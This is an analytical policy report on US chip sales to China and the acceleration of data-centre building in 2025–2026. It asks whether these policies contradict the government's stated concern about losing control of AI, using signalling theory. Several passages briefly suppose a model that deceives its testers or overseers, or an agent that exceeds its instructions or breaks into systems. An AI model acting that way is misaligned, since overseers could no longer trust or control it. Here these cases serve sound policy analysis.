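*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe the sender as an expert whose interests only partly match those of the person taking the advice. If the sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth, the receiver will not trust an exact report, so in equilibrium the sender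 reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

In a simple version of the model, a government's level of worry about AI can be anything from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants foreigners to believe it is 0.1 more worried than it is, because worry makes it look responsible. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what listeners believe and what that side wants them to believe. At most two messages can then be credible. The government will say "not very worried" below 0.3, which listeners take to mean about 0.15, and "worried" above 0.3, which they take to mean about 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because a government at that level would like listeners to believe 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the government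 wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, listeners would learn nothing from what it said.

The model therefore predicts vague official language when two governments' interests partly diverge. Vagueness is not by itself a sign of bad faith, but it limits what anyone can learn from the words.

A government's statements can be informative even when they don't commit it to anything. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They treat diplomatic statements as noisy evidence with some value, particularly when officials stress the same goals consistently over time. Statements may also constrain a government later. If Chinese officials cite Xi's warning about loss of control in regulatory disputes, as Sheehan expects, the leadership will find it harder to treat the warning as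 empty.

### Costly signals

A message can be more believable if sending it requires a sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s, most famously for the job market. An employer cannot directly see how able an applicant is. But if able people find it easier to get a degree than others do, a degree can signal ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it.

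The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways governments can signal their interests credibly. They can "tie their hands" by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, or "sink costs" by incurring them at once, as when a state mobilises troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does next. That leaves room for two more types, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

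*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI. The right-hand column gives some of its examples.

| Type of signal | When the government pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
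| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Small costs may not add much credibility. In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a sender more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did when they were low. The voluntary White House Accord looks like an attempt to tie signatories' hands, but a signatory that broke it would lose little beyond some reputation, and that loss may also be small. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites experiments suggesting that the public punishes leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, and sometimes doesn't punish broken assurances at all.

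Yoder also explains that a signal is credible if a dishonest sender would lose something by sending it, whether or not an honest one would. A government can therefore make a real sacrifice without showing that it fears losing control of AI. If it bans an export to protect its own industry, the ban may be expensive, but a government with the same industry and no such fear would have lost just as much.

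This makes motive important, and motives are often mixed. Yoder gives the example of China's pursuit of maritime jurisdiction in the South China Sea, which could be motivated by natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Foreign governments would draw very different conclusions from each motive. AI policies can have just as many purposes, and a government has reason to stress whichever one its audience will like.

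The absence of costly signals is weaker evidence of insincerity than one might expect. Yoder argues that sincere governments often avoid them too, because the available signals would leave them more vulnerable. A country that slowed its AI industry to prove its concern might fall behind a rival that did not. In the introduction to a book on credible commitments, Dan Reiter (2025) argues that states generally avoid binding themselves because they want the freedom to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, a sincere government will also tend to write AI commitments that it can get out of.

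Even a convincing signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest note that a state's aims can change when its leaders do, or when it becomes more powerful. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, is therefore poor evidence of what the present administration believes.

Most decisions about chips and data centres are not meant as messages. Officials who approve a data centre are usually thinking about jobs, electricity and investment, and hardly at all about what a foreign government will infer. CSET warns that signals can be unintentional and that different audiences may read them differently. The likelihood test still applies, because an action can be evidence of what a government believes even if nobody intended it as a signal.

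### Five questions for each policy

These ideas lead to five questions about any policy that seems to conflict with a government's stated concern:

1. What reason did the government give? An official explanation is also cheap talk, and governments have an incentive to offer a harmless one. But it identifies the belief that matters. If officials say that a chip sale gives them leverage over the buyer, others can check whether they have used it.
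2. Does the action raise the risk of losing control of AI? Some policies mainly affect misuse, trade or military power. A policy that leaves the risk of losing control unchanged cannot contradict a statement about that risk, however unwise the policy may be in other ways.
3. Would an unconcerned government do the same? For a restriction, a yes means that it is weak evidence of concern. For a risky action, the answer will nearly always be yes, so the harder task is to judge how often a concerned government would do it too.
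4. What did the action cost, and who paid? A government that gives up revenue, growth or the support of powerful companies has done more to show its concern than one whose restrictions happen to help its own firms.
5. Can the government undo it? A government that is worried but unsure has good reason to keep its options open. Permanently releasing something it believes to be dangerous therefore counts against its stated concern more heavily than granting a licence it can revoke. For restrictions the reverse holds, because a government that binds its successors gives up more than one that leaves them free to cancel the policy.

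## American chip sales to China, 2025–2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. By May 2026, American officials had approved the export of almost 880,000 AI chips, but Chinese companies received far fewer. In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules, and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments the same week. Five months before Trump's announcement, the administration's Action Plan had called for research into controlling AI, which raises the question of whether the sales contradict it.

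### From the H20 to the H200

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Biden. Nvidia and its American rival AMD responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, such as Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales, but three months later it told Nvidia it could resume them and also cleared AMD's MI308. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the reversal followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. In August the government added a 15% fee on the sales, which Becher calls unprecedented.

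The H200 decision went further, because the H200 was a former flagship that Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market. By late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, Vera Rubin. Both Vera Rubin and Blackwell, the generation in between, remained off limits to Chinese buyers.

### The terms of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

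The policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, provided their memory is also below a set speed. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

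- **Volume.** The exporter may send China and Macau at most half as much of a chip, counted in total processing performance, as it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip went on sale there.
- **Supply.** The exports must not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory must check samples from every shipment in the United States.
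- **Users.** The chips must not go to military users or to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list those in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.
- **Weights.** If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

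The volume cap can allow large exports because it rises with American sales. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could have sent half a million to China. The laboratory only confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed, and its testing has nothing to do with the safety of AI models.

The condition on weights could matter more. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained on rented H200s, because publishing the model gives everyone the weights. BIS did not mention open release in the rule, so it may not have intended this.

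The 25% charge comes from a presidential proclamation issued the day after BIS released the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It is not part of the rule, although Eastland and Ford list it among the rule's conditions in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Legally, it is a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The chips have to enter the country because the required testing must take place in a U.S. laboratory.

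### Chips approved

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released a record of those for AI chip sales to China in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

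The table shows the four buyers named most often in press reports on the records. The counts come from Inquisitr, and the dates and the shares of each request come from Eastland and Ford. The split of Tencent's chips between the two makers comes from *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) in RedState, a partisan conservative outlet. The last column gives the date the Pentagon added each company to its current list of businesses it accuses of aiding China's military.

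| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of its request | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 (half Nvidia, half AMD) | All | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | About 608,000 | | |

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, defended the process, saying that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. But three of the four named companies got all the chips they asked for, while Alibaba got a small fraction of the about 950,000 it requested. Together the four account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, described this as over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China", but the records list chips that BIS approved, many of which were never shipped.

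These counts seem to conflict with an earlier Reuters report, cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. The House records list only 150,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba and Tencent. Both counts could be right if ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for the other 250,000 or more, which is possible because the records list 608,000 chips for other buyers. The counts may also measure different things, since Chinese buyers need permission from both the US and Chinese governments and Cybernews does not specify which one had given it.

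Accounts also differ on how many companies were approved. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, puts the number at around ten, while Cybernews, citing the New York Times, reports that the Commerce Department had cleared dozens of questionable Chinese companies. The larger figure includes companies that handle the chips as well as those that buy them. One of them, New Matrix, is listed as an installer in Nvidia's applications, but reporters found its registered office empty. Nvidia and AMD nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

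### Chips shipped and in use

As of 11 May 2026, United States government records still listed the approved chips as "approved, not shipped". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial". Legis1, a congressional news service, described his testimony as the first official confirmation that H200s had begun to reach China.

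Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to Chinese customers under these licences for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Eastland and Ford treat this as revenue from the H200, but Financial Express (2026) points out that it covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, not just the H200.

Nvidia did not disclose how many chips the $2.4 billion covers. At an assumed average price of $25,000, it would be about 96,000, or 11% of the approved total. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The $2.4 billion can't include all of those chips, because they would have cost only $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. Nvidia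 described its H200 shipments as "limited".

Chinese developers on the mainland could get even fewer chips, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic processors. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November. Nobody has published how many of these chips are running or whether the companies use them to train new models or to serve existing ones.

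### What the chips could train

The approved chips would be an enormous resource if one developer owned all of them. Treating each as capable of 10^15 operations per second, with 40% utilisation, gives:

**879,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^20 operations per second**

At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little over three days. But nobody joined the chips into one cluster. They were meant for competing companies, came from two manufacturers whose chips use different software, and most of them apparently never reached a Chinese data centre.

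A single buyer's allocation is a better guide. Alibaba's 75,000 chips could complete the same run in about 39 days, while the 10,000 or so that several internet companies obtained would need about 290 days. BIS was willing to let at least one Chinese company buy enough chips for a run of this size every six weeks. The known deliveries were enough for roughly one a year. Beijing's import limits explain much of that difference, so the low deliveries are weak evidence of American caution.

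### The turn of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this came about. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, and much of the demand came from Chinese customers.

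The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already acted against part of this trade. On 31 May 2026 it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In mid-November it targeted the rentals themselves with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual and may reflect disagreement between agencies.

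Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, counted across all linked data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a service or small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model.

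The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence from BIS to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

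Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two other restrictions. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the advanced chips they design. The manufacturer must now presume that an advanced chip needs a licence, and has fewer ways to show otherwise.

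BIS says that renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies was already illegal. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations.

The rules quickly affected chipmakers and Chinese AI companies. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held back some chips meant for Chinese customers while waiting for licences. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that the rules could slow development of new models in the short term.

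Nvidia's direct sales stopped in the same week. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was, at least formally, the company's decision. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include a withdrawal of the January policy, so BIS could still approve new H200 sales.

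Huang lost his job a week before the House released the records. The episode raised questions about whether Nvidia and the administration had enforced the export rules properly. Eastland and Ford reported that he was due to brief three House committees behind closed doors on 1 December, and that the Foreign Affairs Committee had asked Kessler to testify early that month.

### The arguments for and against selling

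Kessler argued for the administration in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". AI developers that buy Nvidia's chips also write their software for them, which makes switching suppliers expensive. Chinese companies that depend on American chips provide revenue for Nvidia's next products, and Washington can threaten to cut off their supply. Huang added that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The most important of these is Huawei, which needs customers to fund the development of better chips and to write software for them.

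This argument depends on Chinese companies staying dependent, and Beijing is trying to prevent that. If its import limits reserve most of the market for domestic chips, American sales can't take much business from Huawei. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in July that China was using American chips to relieve a temporary shortage and gain time to switch to its own (FDD 2026). If so, the sales would help China through its most vulnerable period, and its dependence would end as soon as domestic chips were good enough. The administration could reply that even a few years of lost sales would set Huawei back. Neither side can prove its case without knowing how fast Chinese chips would improve with and without American competition.

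Critics in Congress have focused on military use. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and objected to sales to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Democrats also objected, and a December 2025 letter from the offices of Representative Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren described the H200 decision as part of a pattern that "undercuts our nation's security".

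According to licence records, Nvidia applied in April 2026 to sell 40,800 H200 chips to a company in Hong Kong. RedState, citing research by the New York Times and the intelligence firm Strider, reports that the company's owner also controls a manufacturer of parts for Chinese radar and missile systems. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to the company and will not.

Nvidia defends the approvals by saying that they came with strict conditions and followed more than six months of review. BIS adds that several agencies take part in each decision. The January rule excludes military users, but it relies heavily on certifications from exporters and buyers. American officials would struggle to check who is using the chips once they are in China.

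The critics also argue that chip sales reduce the American lead in AI, which leaves less room to delay a model that looks dangerous. Of the arguments in this dispute, this one is the most closely related to loss of control. It assumes that a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, and that Americans would use some of their lead to be cautious.

Lau's warning about slower model development supports the first assumption, although he had an interest in discouraging further restrictions. Moonshot's cancelled lease also suggests that Chinese developers wanted more advanced chips than they could get at home. The second assumption is weaker, because Trump refused in September to slow AI development, and a longer lead might only have led to more powerful American models.

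### Whether the sales contradict the stated concern

The official reasons for both the relaxation and the tightening concerned what a rival state might do with AI, and did not mention loss of control. BIS justified the January rule by the need to preserve American technological superiority. It justified the November rule by the need to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power to threaten national security, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

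The licence conditions are better evidence than the official reasons because they show what BIS required. Exporters had to make nine certifications, on subjects ranging from physical security to American supply. None required a buyer to test its models, report large training runs or show that it could shut a system down. Adding such a condition would have taken little effort, so its absence suggests that concern about losing control of AI had little influence on the decision. However, the administration would have found it awkward to demand from Chinese companies what it did not legally require of American ones.

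Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included export controls on the weights of frontier models, specifically closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and BIS's November rule formally repealed most of it, including these controls.

It is harder to say whether the sales raised the risk of losing control of AI. The chips that arrived probably made little difference. But officials approved many more chips than arrived, and the approvals better reflect how much risk they were willing to accept. They could reasonably have thought the risk was small, because Chinese companies could rent more advanced chips abroad until November 2026. A government that feared losing control of AI might therefore have approved the same licences.

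Reviewing licences one at a time could also hide the total risk, and the volume cap was the main safeguard against this. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. That goal limits China's computing only relative to the United States, so it does not cap how powerful China's models may become.

A government with no fear of losing control of AI would have had good reasons for both the chip sales and the November rule. The sales pleased an important company and brought in money. A 25% charge on one quarter's sales of $2.4 billion, for example, would be about $600 million. The rule hurt American chip companies and their customers in friendly countries, and it risked a quarrel with Xi on the day of a summit, but a government that only wanted to stay ahead of China might have accepted that. The sales are therefore weak evidence against the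 stated concern, and the rule is equally weak evidence for it.

Washington reversed its H20 policy within three months, but it can't recover chips already in China. It has more control over chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the operator depends on American suppliers and can cut off a Chinese customer if BIS insists. A government mainly worried about losing control of AI would therefore have reason to prefer that Chinese customers rent chips rather than buy them. The United States instead opened a route to direct sales in January and restricted rentals in November.

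## American acceleration of data-centre building

Six days before he left office in January 2025, President Biden offered AI companies federal land for new data centres. Companies that accepted would have to sign an agreement with the government on testing the models they developed or ran there. President Trump withdrew the offer in July, in an order that sped up permits for data centres and set no conditions on the models inside them. Because both presidents wanted to build quickly, the conditions they set are better evidence of their concern for control than the building is.

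### Federal land in exchange for testing

In his order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center". He defined this as one that could produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its day. Companies were supposed to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

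The departments had to write ten kinds of terms into the leases. These matter most here:

- **Testing.** The owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, on research and evaluations of the models at the site. The purpose was to assess their "national-security or other significant risks".
- **Security.** Companies had to follow government standards for protecting their facilities and data, including model weights.
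- **Investors.** Companies had to report who financed the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- **Power.** Companies had to obtain enough new clean power to match the site's consumption hour by hour, and pay all the costs.

The testing term came closest to addressing loss of control. Its phrase "other significant risks" is broad enough to include a model that deceives its overseers, a danger Biden had named in his 2023 order. But the term did not require a company to fix or withhold a model that tested badly. The departments could also leave out terms they thought conflicted with national security or the public interest, and a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

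### The permitting order of July 2025

Trump published his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 and signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) the same day. The law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, in three groups. The second group covers building AI infrastructure in the United States.

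Any data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI qualifies for help under this order. Many projects that supply such sites, including power plants, gas pipelines, transmission lines and chip factories, also qualify if the developer commits at least $500 million or the project needs more than 100 megawatts. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each add other projects.

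The order speeds up several kinds of review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies normally study the environmental effects of major projects that they approve or fund. Trump told them to find or create exemptions for work that usually does little environmental harm. They must also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself make a study necessary. The Environmental Protection Agency must change its air, water and waste rules to speed up permits. Officials will assess how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species in a single review. The Army must consider a standard permit for data-centre work that affects rivers and wetlands.

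Trump also opened federal land to data centres. The Interior and Energy departments offer sites they manage, the Defense Department leases space on military bases, and the Environmental Protection Agency looks for polluted industrial land that developers could reuse. The Commerce Department was to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. In September 2026 the Interior Department told its land managers to identify public land for AI data centres, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* in the newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters (2026).

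The July order revoked Biden's order and all of its lease terms in a single sentence. The new order mentions security in places, for instance by making leases on military bases subject to the protection of the base, but it contains no requirement to test models or protect their weights. Trump gave no reason for the revocation. He may have objected mainly to the clean-power and labour provisions, although he could have dropped those and kept the testing.

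### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump expanded the government's role as a user of AI computing. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department's stated aim in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (Department of Energy, 2025) is to double the productivity of American science.

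The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computing power available, and 270 days (until late August 2026) to try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge. The mission therefore began with existing machines, and its direct effect on data-centre construction may be small. It is relevant to loss of control because it gives AI agents more to do. Officials also had to review laboratories where robots could carry out experiments directed by AI.

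The order includes strict rules on cybersecurity, classified information and the vetting of users. These rules protect the platform from people who should not have access to it, but they do not address an agent that has legitimate access and exceeds its instructions. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users and scientific results. The order does not require a record of incidents in which agents misbehaved, though the department could keep one.

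A further order in June 2026 required agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This mainly concerns attacks by people, but the same defences could also stop an AI system that tried to break in.

### The conditions in the 2026 permitting law

By 2026 data centres had become unpopular. In a YouGov poll at the end of August, cited by Our Public Lands & Waters, 51% of Americans said that building them was bad for the country and 20% said it was good. In March seven companies had made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover the cost of the electricity they use. TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced to cover* notes that the pledge was voluntary and vague about what they would pay for. The Standard's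 *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that anger over power bills then helped the Democrats win a landslide in the November elections.

On 3 December Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It gives opponents less time to challenge energy and infrastructure projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue, and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). In return, data centres have to pay for the power they need. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told reporters that developers must supply the power, provide capital upfront and keep electricity prices in the surrounding community from rising (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026).

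*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years under the bill's terms, roughly $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The estimate comes from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill.

Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the bill as it stood in early November, describes three provisions on data centres, covering who pays for power, how sites can sell power from their own batteries and generators, and how utilities report data centres' electricity use. Congress and the president were therefore willing to put costly conditions on data centres when voters cared about the subject. None of the three provisions concerns the testing or control of AI models, though a requirement to test models would probably have cost developers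 far less than new power lines.

### How much building the government caused

American companies would have built many of these data centres without any help from the president. Biden described AI's electricity needs as "vast" in his January 2025 order, months before Trump changed the permit rules. According to Legal 500, a data centre depends first on community support and then on state and local decisions about zoning and permits, so federal permits are often not the main obstacle. Federal approval matters more for sites on federal land and for some of the power lines and pipelines that serve private sites.

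In August 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Developers cannot have expected to build everything they applied for, but building even 1% of the requested data-centre capacity would mean about 43 sites of 100 megawatts each.

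A site of 100 megawatts, the threshold in Trump's permitting order, can do a great deal of training. Suppose that it holds chips comparable to the H200 and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At 40% utilisation:

**number of chips = 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000**

**operations per second = 71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19**

**time for a run of 10^26 FLOP ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days**

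The power per chip is an assumption, and the training time rises in proportion to it. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site would hold 50,000 chips and need about 58 days for the training run. Chips that do more calculations per watt would shorten the run.

If a company would have built this site anyway, and a faster permit lets it open six months earlier, the government has contributed those six months, which is enough time for four such training runs. If the site could not have opened without federal land or a federally approved power line, the government has contributed much more.

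Administration officials said the December law could enable $1.5 trillion in energy investment, though not all of it would serve data centres. The officials have an interest in a high estimate, and Neenan points out that earlier official forecasts of growth from other policies did not come true. But if the officials believe their estimate, they can hardly argue that their policies make no difference to how much training AI companies can do.

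### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. In his letter to the regulators, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), he cited affordable energy, a reliable grid, water and the quality of life in Texas.

Texas knew little about the projects. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators had asked 377 data-centre companies about their use of water and power, and only 28 had replied. Developers now had to disclose their tax breaks, power, cooling, owners and plans to limit noise, among other things. The audit did not cover what AI models the developers would train or whether anyone could shut those models down.

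The pause applied to every type of data centre, including those that mine cryptocurrency, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Projects with their own power supply or in parts of Texas outside the main grid could probably go ahead. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the measure "all hat and no cattle", and other critics also thought it weak.

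Delaying AI data centres can slow AI development whatever the motive, so the pause may have slightly reduced the risk of losing control of AI. But it is not evidence that anyone in government was worried about that risk. Abbott would have had the same reasons to order an audit even if he had never heard of loss of control, and he is a governor, not a federal official.

His order does show that a government in the United States can stop a large number of data centres quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on data centres, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

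### Whether a lead buys time

A government that fears losing control of AI could still want to build data centres as fast as possible, because more computing power could lengthen its developers' lead and give them time to fix safety problems. Suppose American developers are a year ahead of their Chinese rivals and find that their newest model deceives its testers. They could spend six months fixing the problem and remain ahead. With a lead of two months, the same delay would put them four months behind, and they would be under much more pressure to release the model as it was.

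When Biden signed his order, Vice President Kamala Harris made a related argument in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025). She recalled her speech in London during the 2023 safety summit, where she had described a future in which AI serves the public interest. She said it was "imperative" to that future that the United States remain the global leader. She did not say that the country might use its lead to slow down.

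Theft is a weak point in the argument, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once, however many years went into building data centres. Biden's lease terms on security addressed this danger. Trump's permitting order removed those terms without replacing them, so even someone who wants a long lead has reason to object to the order.

American companies also compete with one another. The United States may be a year ahead of China while its best developer is only weeks ahead of the next American one. That developer cannot pause for six months without losing its domestic lead, unless its rivals also pause, by choice or by government order. Faster permits do little to solve this problem because they help all the companies. The regular meetings that companies promised in the White House Accord could help only if the companies were willing to discuss delays.

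Most importantly, someone has to use the time a lead provides to be cautious. In a post on 14 September, which Our Public Lands & Waters reproduces, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who sees the lead as victory has little reason to use it for caution. A later president could decide differently and would inherit whatever lead existed by then.

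Trump has also argued that refusing data centres would be pointless, writing in November that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want". If so, building one in the United States would add almost nothing to the world's total computing power. But his government bars Chinese buyers from Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so a Chinese site could not simply replace an American one. China may well build more data centres, but it would have reason to do so whether or not an American town accepted one.

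### What the building implies about the concern

Trump's stated reasons for speeding up data-centre construction were technological dominance, prosperity, national security and competition with China. A government that did not believe AI could escape human control would have had the same reasons to build. Biden's record suggests that a government worried about losing control of AI might also have built quickly. His administration gave the most precise official American description of loss of control, but still wanted frontier data centres running at full capacity within three years.

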